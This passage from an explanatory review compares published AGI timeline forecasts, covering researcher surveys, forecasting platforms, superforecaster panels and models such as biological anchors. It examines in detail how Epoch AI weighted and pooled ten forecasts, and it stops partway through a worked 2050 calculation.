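# Reviews and Dashboards That Compile AGI Timeline Forecasts

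## What do reviews and dashboards of AGI forecasts compile?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Researchers, professional forecasters, market traders and company executives have all published estimates of when it will arrive, and several organisations compile them. The dates these collections report can differ by decades. Our World in Data's *AI timelines* (2023) opens with a chart of answers from 356 AI experts, half of whom gave a date before 2061 for a 50% chance of human-level AI. *AGI/Singularity*, by Dilmegani, an analyst at the technology research firm AIMultiple, draws on about 10,000 predictions and estimates that AGI will arrive between the late 2020s and the early 2030s.

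Dilmegani also lists the survey behind Our World in Data's chart, and he notes that most surveys of researchers put the 50% point between 2047 and 2061. His headline range therefore cannot come from the surveys alone. It presumably also draws on the more recent forecasts he lists from forecasting platforms, markets and executives.

A compilation is a published review, dataset or dashboard that sets AGI forecasts from several sources side by side. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Their advice on using forecasts is mainly for US agencies, Congress and the national security community. They recommend that planners use forecasts to build scenarios rather than optimise around a single date. Language models did most of the drafting of the review, and RAND's researchers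 directed, checked and revised it. The careers charity 80,000 Hours wrote *Shrinking AGI timelines* for non-experts who want to know what the experts think. The campaign group PauseAI lists predictions in *Timelines to AGI* and urges readers to act as if AGI could come within months. That conclusion rests more on the stakes, which PauseAI takes to include human extinction, than on the dates in the list.

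### The milestones

Forecasts of "AGI" do not all concern the same event. Sarma and colleagues define AGI as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. Dilmegani defines it as a system that matches human cognitive abilities across all tasks. The second definition could be much harder to meet if a few kinds of work turn out to be much harder to automate than the rest.

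Transformative AI (TAI) is defined by its effect on the world rather than its abilities. Our World in Data reproduces the researcher Ajeya Cotra's definition, which is software with "at least as profound an impact on the world's trajectory as the Industrial Revolution". One example would be a "virtual professional", a program that can do roughly everything an educated person could do remotely from a computer, a hundred times faster and at similar or lower cost. Machines that complement human workers could also have such an impact, so TAI might come before any machine that can replace everybody. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports a survey that instead defined TAI as a year in which world output exceeds its previous annual peak by more than 15%.

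Two further milestones come from surveys of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once machines, without human help, can do every task better than people and at lower cost. Full automation of labour is reached when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than people. For both milestones, AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. For HLMI only, it also told them to assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption.

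Respondents place these two milestones many decades apart, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) say in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they do not know why. The abbreviation "HLMI" can also mislead, because its meaning varies between surveys. In a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, it stands for human-level machine intelligence, which requires machines to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, a lower bar than every task.

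### Surveys of AI researchers

The AI Impacts surveys, which began in 2016, are the best-known source in this family, and most compilations use at least one of them. For the 2022 round, the organisers wrote to 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 answered, a response rate of 17%. Our World in Data's chart shows the number as 356 because only that many gave complete answers to the question about human-level AI. The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents and drew on six publication venues instead of two. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all of the 2023 questions repeat those of 2016 and 2022, so the rounds can be compared over time.

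A fourth round took place in December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the organisers sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 remained after they removed people invited by mistake. Compilations that treat the 2023 round as the latest, including AIMultiple's, are one round behind. The organisers think the 2024 round probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less in the venues where the organisers found addresses.

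The date that a compilation copies from these surveys is calculated from many individual answers. In 2023, 1,714 respondents answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the one on full automation of labour. Each gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half received fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the number of years, while the other half received fixed dates and supplied the probabilities. This difference in wording shifts the answers. Grace and colleagues then fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The published median is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

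Compilers also include smaller and older surveys. Dilmegani counts eleven surveys in all, including one of 21 attendees at an AGI conference in 2009, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's survey of 550 participants in 2012 and 2013, and Zhang's survey of 296 experts in 2019. Surveys are appealing for their breadth, since they take in many people whose careers do not depend on AGI. Grace and colleagues concede a weakness, which is that the respondents are experts in AI research, and forecasting is a separate skill.

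### Forecasting platforms and markets

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast. Users state how likely they think each possible date is, and Metaculus scores their accuracy and combines their forecasts into a "community prediction". It is not a prediction market, though Dilmegani groups it with Manifold and Kalshi as one. On those two sites, participants buy and sell positions on an outcome, with play money on Manifold and real money on Kalshi. The price serves as a probability, and it depends on who is willing to stake something and how much. Metaculus has no trades or prices, so its community prediction depends instead on who chooses to forecast and on the formula that pools the forecasts.

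The question that compilations cite most often is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), which had attracted about 1,900 forecasters by August 2026. To count, a single unified software system must meet four conditions:

- It reliably passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a human, with text, images and audio files allowed.
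- It has general robotic capabilities, enough to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions.
- It answers questions across many fields of expertise with high accuracy.
- It solves programming problems of the kind that employers set in job interviews.

80,000 Hours considers this definition both too strict and too loose. Robotics lags behind the rest of AI, so the second condition could remain unmet even after AI can do most remote work. But none of the four conditions requires a system to pursue a long project or produce a new scientific insight, so a system might meet them all and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

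Metaculus also hosts an easier question about "weakly general" AI, and a compiler who uses it will report an earlier date. Manifold's question of the same title copies the Metaculus criteria, but a page from that market shows only 23 traders. Another Manifold market, with over 1,100 participants, is about the year in which an AI first passes a high-quality adversarial Turing test. The Kalshi market that Dilmegani cites is about whether OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, will achieve AGI by 2030, rather than whether anyone will. It gives the probability of meeting that deadline, not a predicted date.

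### Superforecaster panels

A superforecaster is someone with a record of accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, usually on political and economic questions that resolved within a year or so. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). According to Hadshar, participants worked in stages over four months, first forecasting alone, then arguing in teams and revising their forecasts. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2060, so the organisers rewarded long-range answers through "reciprocal scoring", which does not depend on the outcome.

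Few of the 169 participants gave a forecast for any one AGI date. Nine AI specialists and 32 to 34 superforecasters answered the question on when "advanced AI" would arrive. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT changed many people's minds, so the XPT forecasts reflect what careful generalists believed before then.

Samotsvety is a small team of forecasters with strong results on Metaculus and in forecasting contests. Eight of its members published AGI forecasts in January 2023, updating a set from 2022. They defined AGI as a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test against a human from the top 5% who has access to experts on various topics. Neither this definition nor the XPT's exactly matches the Metaculus definition, although 80,000 Hours labels both forecasts as using it. The XPT question drops the robotics condition and instead requires the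 system to learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. Samotsvety's definition includes only the Turing test, though against a stronger opponent.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a continuing project of the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes it as a series of monthly surveys on AI's capabilities, adoption and effects, with computer scientists, economists and technologists among the experts. In the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, 205 experts, 52 superforecasters and 601 members of the public took part. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* also covers nearer events, such as how long a software task AI will be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. Because those questions will resolve soon, they allow an early test of the panel's accuracy, which the XPT's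 distant dates do not.

LEAP's AGI date is the panel's forecast of the year by which half of its members will agree that AGI exists. The forecast assumes that AGI will arrive, so it leaves out the possibility that it never does. An earlier LEAP report presented a similar result, about a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, as a plain probability. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, the institute corrected the wording after readers objected.

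### Explicit models

Model-based forecasts are calculated from stated inputs, whereas surveys, platforms and panels collect judgments. The model-based forecast that compilers cite most is Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020. Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, using quantities from biology as yardsticks. One is the computation a human brain performs from birth to about age 32, and another is all the computation evolution performed on the way to the human brain. *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines* (Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla, 2023) summarises the estimates as running from about 10^24 operations to about 10^52.

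Cotra spread probability over that enormous range, then projected when a developer could afford each amount of computation, given how fast algorithms become more efficient, hardware prices fall and companies increase their spending on a training run. Combining the two parts gives the probability, for each year, that the necessary computation is affordable. Cotra thought this probability overestimated the chance of TAI in the next few years, when data or testing could cause delays, and underestimated it in the far future, by when researchers might have found an entirely different route. She used it as a rough estimate of the chance of TAI for the decades in between.

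Cotra's model is an inside-view model, which means it works from the details of AI progress. Outside-view models ignore most of those details and start from historical base rates, for example by treating each year of AI research since 1956 as a failed attempt to build AGI. The strength of both kinds is that a critic can change an input and see how much the forecast date changes.

### Statements by company leaders

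The last group consists of remarks in interviews, essays and conference sessions. 80,000 Hours says that company leaders see the next generation of systems before anyone else but have an incentive to talk up their own work. Their remarks are also hard to compile because executives seldom give probabilities and each uses their own definition of AGI. Dilmegani reports that in early 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave AGI roughly a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. In an October 2026 interview, Hassabis said he expected it within two to three years. The first remark can be charted as a median beside the surveys, but the second gives only a range, so anyone plotting it has to guess how sure he was.

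### Median dates, 25% dates and the curve behind them

Most of these sources, though not the executives, give some form of cumulative distribution, a curve that shows the probability that AGI will have arrived by each year. The curve never falls, and a compiler can use it to find either the probability for a given year or the year for a given probability.

The community prediction on Metaculus' general AI question shows how it works. In a copy from August 2025, the curve passes through these points:

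| Probability that general AI has arrived | Date |
|---|---|
| 25% | November 2027 |
| 50% | July 2032 |
| 75% | December 2041 |

The forecasters collectively gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by November 2027 and a 50% chance of arriving by July 2032. A compilation that quotes 25% dates will list this forecast as 2027, while one that quotes medians will list it as 2032. Reading the 25% date as "when AGI is expected" is a mistake, since the same forecasters saw a 75% chance that AGI would come later.

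The curve takes less than five years to rise from 25% to 50% but more than nine to go from 50% to 75%, and it assigns a 1.4% probability to dates after 2199. AGI forecasts typically have this long tail, which readers can't see when a headline gives only a single year.

### The main compilations

The compilations below differ in how many families they draw on and how they use them. Wynroe and colleagues wrote theirs for the research institute Epoch AI, whose staff weighted each forecast by how much they trusted it. *Timelines to Transformative AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, covers a wide range of predictions without claiming to be comprehensive. AIMultiple repeatedly revises its page, *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?* by Dilmegani. In May 2025 it covered 8,590 predictions, and Dilmegani still summarised the researcher surveys as pointing to around 2040. 80,000 Hours has updated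 parts of its review and returned to the subject in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), an episode recorded in July. Unlike these, a live dashboard by Goodheart Labs merges current numbers from platforms and markets into one forecast.

| Compilation | First published | Latest revision | Source families | Weighted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wynroe and colleagues, Epoch AI | January 2023 | Later update with newer Samotsvety figures | Models, researcher survey, Metaculus, superforecasters, two individuals | Yes, by staff trust in each forecast |
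| Our World in Data | February 2023 | February 2023 | Three researcher surveys, Metaculus, one model | No |
| *Timelines to Transformative AI* | 2024 | 2024 | Surveys, forecasts, individual predictions | No |
| 80,000 Hours | 2025 | February 2026 (Metaculus figures) | Company leaders, researcher survey, Metaculus, two superforecaster groups | No numerical weights |
| Dilmegani, AIMultiple | Running page | Edition dated November 9, 2026 | Eleven surveys, platforms and markets, Samotsvety, leaders and individual researchers | No stated weights |
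| Sarma and colleagues, RAND | April 2026 | April 2026 | Surveys, platforms and markets, models, scenarios | No |
| Goodheart Labs dashboard | Live | Continuous | Metaculus, Manifold, Kalshi | Merges its inputs into one forecast |

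## Which forecasts did Epoch AI's review include, and how were they weighted?

Epoch AI's January 2023 review, by Keith Wynroe, David Atkinson and Jaime Sevilla, covers ten forecasts, five from models and five from people. Epoch AI wanted to describe the most influential forecasts and their methods, restate each as a set of probabilities, and show how much its own staff trusted each one. Issue #7 of the newsletter Future Matters called the review the best existing summary of what was then known about AI timelines.

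### What the selection rule let in

Epoch AI's review included only forecasts that had a fairly detailed explanation and were easy to summarise as probabilities. It left out the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for expecting AGI unusually soon, because he had explained it in less detail. It also left out David Roodman's *Modelling the Human Trajectory*, an influential study of long-run economic growth, because it contains no explicit forecast.

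The rule also excluded forecasts based on financial market data. According to replies on the Effective Altruism Forum to a question about Epoch's announcement of the review, nobody had derived a full probability distribution from interest rates, because doing so requires several further assumptions, including some about growth after TAI arrives. The reviewers also had not come across any hedge fund forecasts that they could readily quantify.

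The rule is sensible for a review that explains methods, but a well-explained forecast is not necessarily accurate. The resulting selection also goes out of date quickly. Kokotajlo now publishes forecasts based on an explicit model, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that his median for an "automated coder" has moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI system reaches this milestone when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. He would probably qualify today, although the milestone is narrower than AGI.

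### Models as priors, judgments as posteriors

Epoch AI divides the ten forecasts into model-based and judgment-based groups. It treats the model-based forecasts as "prior-forming", a prior being what someone believes before considering a particular body of evidence. It treats the judgment-based forecasts as "posterior-forming", meaning they represent what a person or group believes after considering everything they know, which may include the models.

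Averaging all ten forecasts would count some of the models twice, once directly and once through the forecasts of people who had read them, which is a good reason to keep the two groups separate. Epoch AI therefore calculated a combined forecast for each group and did not weight the two against each other, although a reader of the announcement asked how much weight each should get.

The table shows the ten forecasts as Epoch AI recorded them. Where a source did not give a probability for one of these years, the reviewers estimated it from a fitted curve. The weights add up to 1 within each group.

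| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model-based** | | | | | |
| Biological anchors (Cotra) | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors (Davidson) | 6% | 11% | 20% | After 2100 | 0.28 |
| Insights-based model | 4% | 8% | 15% | After 3000 | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 | 0.03 |
| Phase transitions | 3% | 8% | 21% | After 2100 | 0.16 |
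| **Judgment-based** | | | | | |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 12% | 40% | 74% | 2059 | 0.08 |
| Metaculus, October 2022 | 29% | 63% | 83% | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Samotsvety, January 2023 | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2043 | 0.40 |
| Cotra's personal forecast, 2022 | 15% | 60% | 97% | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Karnofsky | 24% | 44% | 67% | 2060 | 0.12 |

The review labels all of these numbers as probabilities of "TAI/AGI", but they concern different events. For example, Samotsvety forecast when an AI would pass a Turing test, while the whole brain emulation model estimates when a computer could run a detailed simulation of a human brain.

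### The five models

Cotra's **biological anchors** model gives, for each year, the chance that developers can afford the computation that a transformative system requires. In AXRP's interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she said she counts AI as transformative if it makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every 2.5 years instead of every 25. Some of her estimates start from the size of the human brain. These also depend on an "effective horizon", which is roughly the length of thought the system has to handle at once. Training takes more computation when the horizon is longer.

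Epoch AI lists the 2020 figures in the table as the chance of TAI, but Hadshar labels them as the chance that the computation required for TAI is "attainable". Strictly, the 8% for 2030 is the probability that somebody could afford the training run by then.

The biological yardsticks affect the forecast less than expected, though they look like the weakest part of the model. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the forecast barely changes if one keeps only the most plausible yardstick, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days.

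The serious error was in Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. She wrote that she had spent less time on this than on any other main component. Her chief source was a single paper on image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, had halved every 16 months. She suspected that progress towards a transformative system would be slower, and assumed a halving time of about two and a half years, or an improvement of roughly 30% a year. Epoch AI later estimated the rate for leading AI systems at about 200% a year, or a tripling.

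Some people already doubted this number before the review came out. In the comments on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), a reader said he had heard from Sevilla and others that recent data suggested efficiency was doubling every year.

Growth rates compound, so the error had a large effect on the date. In 2023, Tom Davidson published an extended version of the model that allows for AI speeding up its own development, and its median was 2043. John Crox reran that version in 2025 using Epoch AI's measurements and got 2030. Crox's result is for Davidson's extension, not the model in the review, but Astral Codex Ten argues that most of the corrections apply to both.

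**Semi-informative priors.** Davidson's earlier model, which Epoch AI included, estimates the chance of developing TAI using only how long people have been trying to build it, how much effort they have put in, and the fact that they have not yet succeeded. It generalises Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the chance of success on the next attempt after *n* failures as 1/(*n* + 2).

Suppose each year from 1956 to 2019 was one failed attempt. After 64 failures, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20% chance within the next 16 years. But it also implies that the field had a 50% chance of success in its first year, which is absurd. If the first-year chance is 1 in 100 instead, the probability for those 16 years drops to about 9%. Davidson gave weights to a range of such rules, then adjusted the weights according to how well each rule had predicted the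 failures so far.

The result depends on the first-attempt probability, the starting date and what counts as an attempt. For instance, counting researcher-years instead of calendar years gives more attempts per year as the field grows. The model also doesn't account for what existing AI systems can do. Any year without TAI counts as a failure, even if AI improves enormously.

The **insights-based model** starts from a guess about what fraction of the discoveries needed for AI have already been made. Its developers then counted past discoveries at least as significant as the LSTM, a neural-network design for sequences such as text. They fitted a straight line to the count since 1945 and extended it to get the probability that the remaining discoveries will be made by any given year.

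Users can enter their own guess about progress so far or use a Pareto distribution, which leaves a substantial chance that the discoveries still to come vastly outnumber those already made. This helps explain why the median is later than the year 3000. The straight line could also be wrong in either direction, since discoveries could slow down once researchers have made the easy ones, or speed up as more people and money enter the field.

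The whole brain emulation model estimates when it will be possible to simulate an entire human brain with high fidelity. This requires sufficiently powerful hardware, a project that can pay for it, scanning at high enough resolution, and enough neuroscience to interpret the scan. The model draws a random arrival date for each requirement and takes the latest, then repeats the process many times to build a distribution.

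The model draws the four dates independently, although better scanning would probably speed up neuroscience. Including that link would tend to make the forecast date for emulation earlier. Each distribution also relies heavily on the developer's own judgment.

A bigger difficulty is that brain emulation is only one route to TAI, and TAI could easily arrive by another route first. Epoch AI suggests reading the forecast as a kind of latest date for TAI, in case machine learning fails or progresses very slowly. Even that reading has a problem, because TAI from another source would reduce the incentive to develop emulation at all. A reader of Epoch's announcement questioned averaging this model with the others, since it describes a separate path.

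**Phase transitions.** The last model comes from Metaculus' *Phase transitions and AGI*, an essay Ege Erdil entered in a forecasting contest. It builds on the economist Robin Hanson's division of economic history into foraging, farming and industry, each growing much faster than the one before. The foraging economy doubled about 8.9 times before farming took over, and the farming economy about 7.5 times before industry did. The industrial economy has doubled around ten times so far.

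Erdil used the two completed phases to estimate how many doublings the current one has left. His preferred version gives a 14% chance that the current phase will end within two more doublings, or roughly 40 years at the current growth rate. As a cross-check, he gave a simpler estimate of about 10% per doubling, which puts the median around seven doublings, or about 140 years, away. He then estimated a 65% chance that AI would cause the next transition, since a technology nobody can yet foresee might come first.

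The essay illustrates what Epoch AI means by a prior. Moving from Erdil's 14% to even odds requires evidence that is about six times more likely if the transition is near than if it is not. Erdil thought that AI progress at the time was much weaker evidence than that.

Two completed phases are very little data, and the forecast depends heavily on the choice of distribution. Erdil also tried a Pareto distribution, which gave much later dates, but he preferred an exponential one because the Pareto assigns too much probability to thousands of further doublings, which may be physically impossible. Epoch AI's entry for this model also contains a mistake, because it gives 2042 as the year by which the probability reaches 10%, but only 8% for 2050.

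### The five judgment-based forecasts

The 2022 AI Impacts survey had the most participants of any forecast in the review but received the smallest weight among the judgment-based forecasts, 0.08. Its response rate was only 17%, and Epoch AI notes that the results could be biased if people who expect AGI soon are more likely to answer. Epoch AI's staff disagreed about how much to trust the survey, partly because respondents were self-selected.

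**Metaculus.** The reviewers copied the community prediction on 11 October 2022, seven weeks before the release of ChatGPT, when 314 people had contributed to it. Metaculus users had a strong overall record, but Epoch AI points out that this does not establish how good they are at long-range forecasts about AI.

Samotsvety's forecast had the highest weight in its group and was also the most recent, because Epoch AI had asked the team for an update. *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* (Samotsvety, 2023) reports that the forecasters met on 21 January 2023. An AI would pass their Turing test if at least half of the judges rated it more human than at least a third of the human participants. The team knew this definition was imperfect and told its members to follow the spirit of it.

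The eight members' median dates ranged from 2034 to 2060, and their probabilities for 2030 ranged from 20% to 40%. Two gave no date for a 90% chance because they thought a catastrophe might prevent AGI from ever being developed.

Samotsvety had previously given AGI a 32% chance of arriving by late 2042. Its new average forecast has a median of 2041. The team attributes the change to spending more time thinking, gaining more experience with the latest AI systems, and relying less on historical base rates and more on how events might unfold year by year, including a possible war over Taiwan. It cautions that its track record comes mostly from short-term questions, and that members who find AI important may have been more likely to take part.

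Epoch AI's numbers differ slightly from the team's own because the reviewers fitted a curve to each member's answers before combining them. This moved the median from 2041 to 2043. The refitted curve reaches 10% in 2024, although no member had given a date before 2025.

Two years after publishing the biological anchors model, Cotra moved her own median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, a change recorded in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022). In her 2022 update, she gave three main reasons: a lower bar for what counts as transformative, the possibility that training on short tasks is enough, and surprisingly fast progress in the field. She was still using the biological anchors framework, so this forecast is closely related to the model.

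**Karnofsky.** Holden Karnofsky gave TAI more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where Cotra worked. His Cold Takes post *Where AI forecasting stands today* lists biological anchors and the question behind Davidson's model among the approaches he considered.

The 24% for 2030 in the table comes from a curve that Epoch AI fitted to his figures for 2060 and 2100, ignoring the one for 2036. The curve rises much faster in the early years than his own statement suggests, and the reviewers warn that it probably misses important parts of his view.

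### How eight staff members set the weights

Eight unnamed Epoch AI staff members rated the forecasts. For each model, they estimated how likely it was that its assumptions and method were "essentially accurate". For each judgment-based forecast, they estimated how likely it was that the forecaster was well calibrated on this question. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen.

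The reviewers then scaled each person's numbers to add up to 1 within each group and averaged the results across the eight people. This scaling removed information about overall confidence, so a staff member who suspected that all five models were wrong could not show it in the final weights. Someone who gave each model a 2% chance of being accurate would end up with the same weights as someone who gave each a 20% chance, one-fifth per model. Epoch AI describes the weights as a rough indication of relative trustworthiness and says that they do not necessarily reflect when its staff expect TAI.

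The individual answers varied widely. In the table below, the third column adds together the three outside-view models: semi-informative priors, insights and phase transitions.

| Staff member | Biological anchors | All outside-view models | Samotsvety | Cotra's personal forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
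| 4 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 7 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

Staff disagreed most about biological anchors, which received weights from 0.14 to 0.83. Epoch AI says its team was split between people who weighted inside-view and outside-view models equally and people who preferred the inside view. That describes seven of the eight staff members fairly well, but the fifth staff member gave almost four-fifths of the weight to outside-view models. The average of 0.50 for biological anchors therefore combines opposing views on whether to forecast AI from its technical details or from history.

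The staff agreed more about which models to discount. Nobody gave whole brain emulation a weight above 0.07. They saw little connection between it and current AI progress, and its projections of computing power had already proved inaccurate.

Samotsvety's weights ran from 0.24 to 0.55. According to the review, staff "unanimously" scored this forecast highly. Nobody gave it a low weight, but two of the eight gave their highest weight to Cotra's personal forecast and one to Metaculus. Staff who trusted the biological anchors model also tended to trust Cotra's personal forecast, but the first staff member gave the model 0.76 and Cotra's forecast only 0.15.

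The eight staff weights average 0.52 for biological anchors and 0.14 for phase transitions, compared with published averages of 0.50 and 0.16. These differences are too small to change the overall results. Readers who disagree with the staff's weights can enter their own in a tool on Epoch AI's website.

### What has changed since 2023

The dated forecasts in the review run from Cotra's 2020 report to Samotsvety's January 2023 meeting. Epoch AI wrote that it hoped to return to the review and add significant new forecasts, but apart from substituting Samotsvety's newer numbers shortly after publication, it does not appear to have done so. That statement was still on the page in August 2026, and the recent work listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, which runs to the end of July 2026, includes no revision.

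Several inputs now have newer versions, including a larger researcher survey by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) and a Metaculus forecast whose median had moved from 2039 to 2032 by August 2025. Erdil, who went on to work at Epoch AI, gave dates of 2045 or later on the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is still 30 years away*. Those dates are late by current standards but much earlier than the median in his essay.

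Cotra's change of mind matters most for the review because she produced its highest-weighted model and one of its personal forecasts. In a February 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, she said that in the early 2030s AI would probably outperform the best human experts at every task that can be done remotely from a computer. In 2020, she used a different milestone, a tenfold increase in growth, though she expects things to move much faster once AI can outperform experts at these tasks.

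Cotra has continued to revise her expectations since then. In her predictions for 2026, published that January, she gave a 10% chance that AI research at the leading company would be almost fully automated by the end of the year, meaning that the company could dismiss its entire technical staff and its progress would slow by less than a quarter. She also expected that by December AI would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she thought that 24 hours was much too low and guessed more than 100. She kept the 10% estimate, which other forecasters had told her seemed a bit high, and said she no longer saw any solid trend that ruled out full automation soon.

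## How did Epoch AI combine the forecasts, and how much did the weights matter?

The two combined forecasts that Epoch AI calculated are far apart:

| Combined forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 10% date | Median date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2032 | 2089 | 3022 |
| Judgments | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2025 | 2045 | 2107 |

The combined median of 2089 is a compromise between two groups of models with very different forecasts, and none of the five models has a median near that date. Biological anchors and whole brain emulation both pass 50% by the mid-2060s, while the three outside-view models reach only 15% to 21% by 2100.

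### Fitting a curve to each forecast

Most of the sources gave probabilities for only a few years. To combine them for every year, Epoch AI fitted a gamma distribution to each forecast's known pairs of year and probability. A gamma distribution describes a waiting time. If *t* is the number of years from the starting date, its density is

*f*(*t*) = *t*^(*k*−1) · e^(−*t*/*θ*) / (Γ(*k*) · *θ*^*k*)

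where *k* sets the shape of the curve, *θ* stretches it over more or fewer years, and Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the total probability equal 1. The probability of arrival by a given year is the area under this curve up to that year. The distribution gives no probability to the past and has a long tail into the future, which suits AI forecasts. When *k* is 1, it becomes the exponential distribution, in which the chance of arrival in the next year stays the same for as long as AI has not arrived.

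The procedure comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), whose respondents never saw the curves fitted to their answers.

A gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examined how much this matters in the 2023 survey. The typical fit was acceptable, but in about the worst 15% of fits, the curve matched two of a respondent's answers and largely missed the third. For example, one respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of arriving within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%.

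Adamczewski then replaced the gamma distributions with more flexible curves that pass through all three points. The combined forecast hardly changed, apparently because most of the individual fits had been good enough. That is reassuring for a survey with more than a thousand respondents, but less so for Epoch AI's review, which combined five curves at a time and gave the biological anchors curve half the weight, so an error in that curve would directly affect the combined forecast.

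### Two rules for pooling

For the models, Epoch AI used a weighted linear average. If *F*₁(*t*) to *F*₅(*t*) are the probabilities that the five models give for arrival by year *t*, and *w*₁ to *w*₅ are their weights, the combined probability is

*F*(*t*) = *w*₁*F*₁(*t*) + *w*₂*F*₂(*t*) + … + *w*₅*F*₅(*t*)

Each model starts from different assumptions. If exactly one set of assumptions is correct, the overall probability of TAI is an average of the models' probabilities, each weighted by the probability that the model's assumptions hold. The staff's weights serve as estimates of those probabilities.

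The five models only partly fit this description. Perhaps none of them is right, but the reviewers excluded that possibility when they scaled the weights to add up to 1. Davidson's semi-informative priors and Cotra's biological anchors could also both be right, because they use different information about the same future.

For the judgments, Epoch AI used a weighted geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 60% chance is odds of 1.5. The rule raises each forecaster's odds to the power of that forecaster's weight and multiplies the results:

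*O*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*)/(1−*F*₁(*t*))]^*w*₁ × … × [*F*₅(*t*)/(1−*F*₅(*t*))]^*w*₅

The combined probability is *O*(*t*)/(1 + *O*(*t*)). Taking a weighted average of the log odds gives the same answer. Epoch AI changed the rule because these forecasters had already considered everything they knew. The aim is therefore to pool their information, not to weigh rival hypotheses of which one must be true, and the reviewers followed what they call forecasting best practices for doing this.

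The two rules treat extreme probabilities differently. Adamczewski gives the example of two forecasters, one at 10% and the other at 1%. The linear average is 5.5%, and the geometric rule gives about 3.2%. If the second forecaster drops to 0.1%, the linear average falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric rule falls to about 1.0%. The geometric rule's sensitivity is an advantage if the forecaster has a good reason for being so confident. If not, one overconfident person can shift the combined probability too far, and a forecaster who gives exactly 0% forces it to zero unless someone else gives 100%.

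That problem made the geometric rule unworkable for the researcher survey, where many fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0 or 1 in almost any given year. Epoch AI's judgment-based result therefore uses both rules. The survey forecast was a linear average of its respondents' curves, which the reviewers then pooled geometrically with the other four forecasts. They also used the geometric rule to combine the curves of Samotsvety's eight members.

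### Working through the 2050 figures

Epoch AI's table gives enough information to check the combined results by hand. The recalculations from here on use the rounded probabilities and average weights that Epoch AI published, but they are not Epoch AI's own.

For the judgments, the calculation goes as follows:

| Forecast | Probability by 2050 | Odds | Weight | Odds raised to the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
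| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 40% | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.97 |
| Metaculus | 63% | 1.70 | 0.23 | 1.13 |
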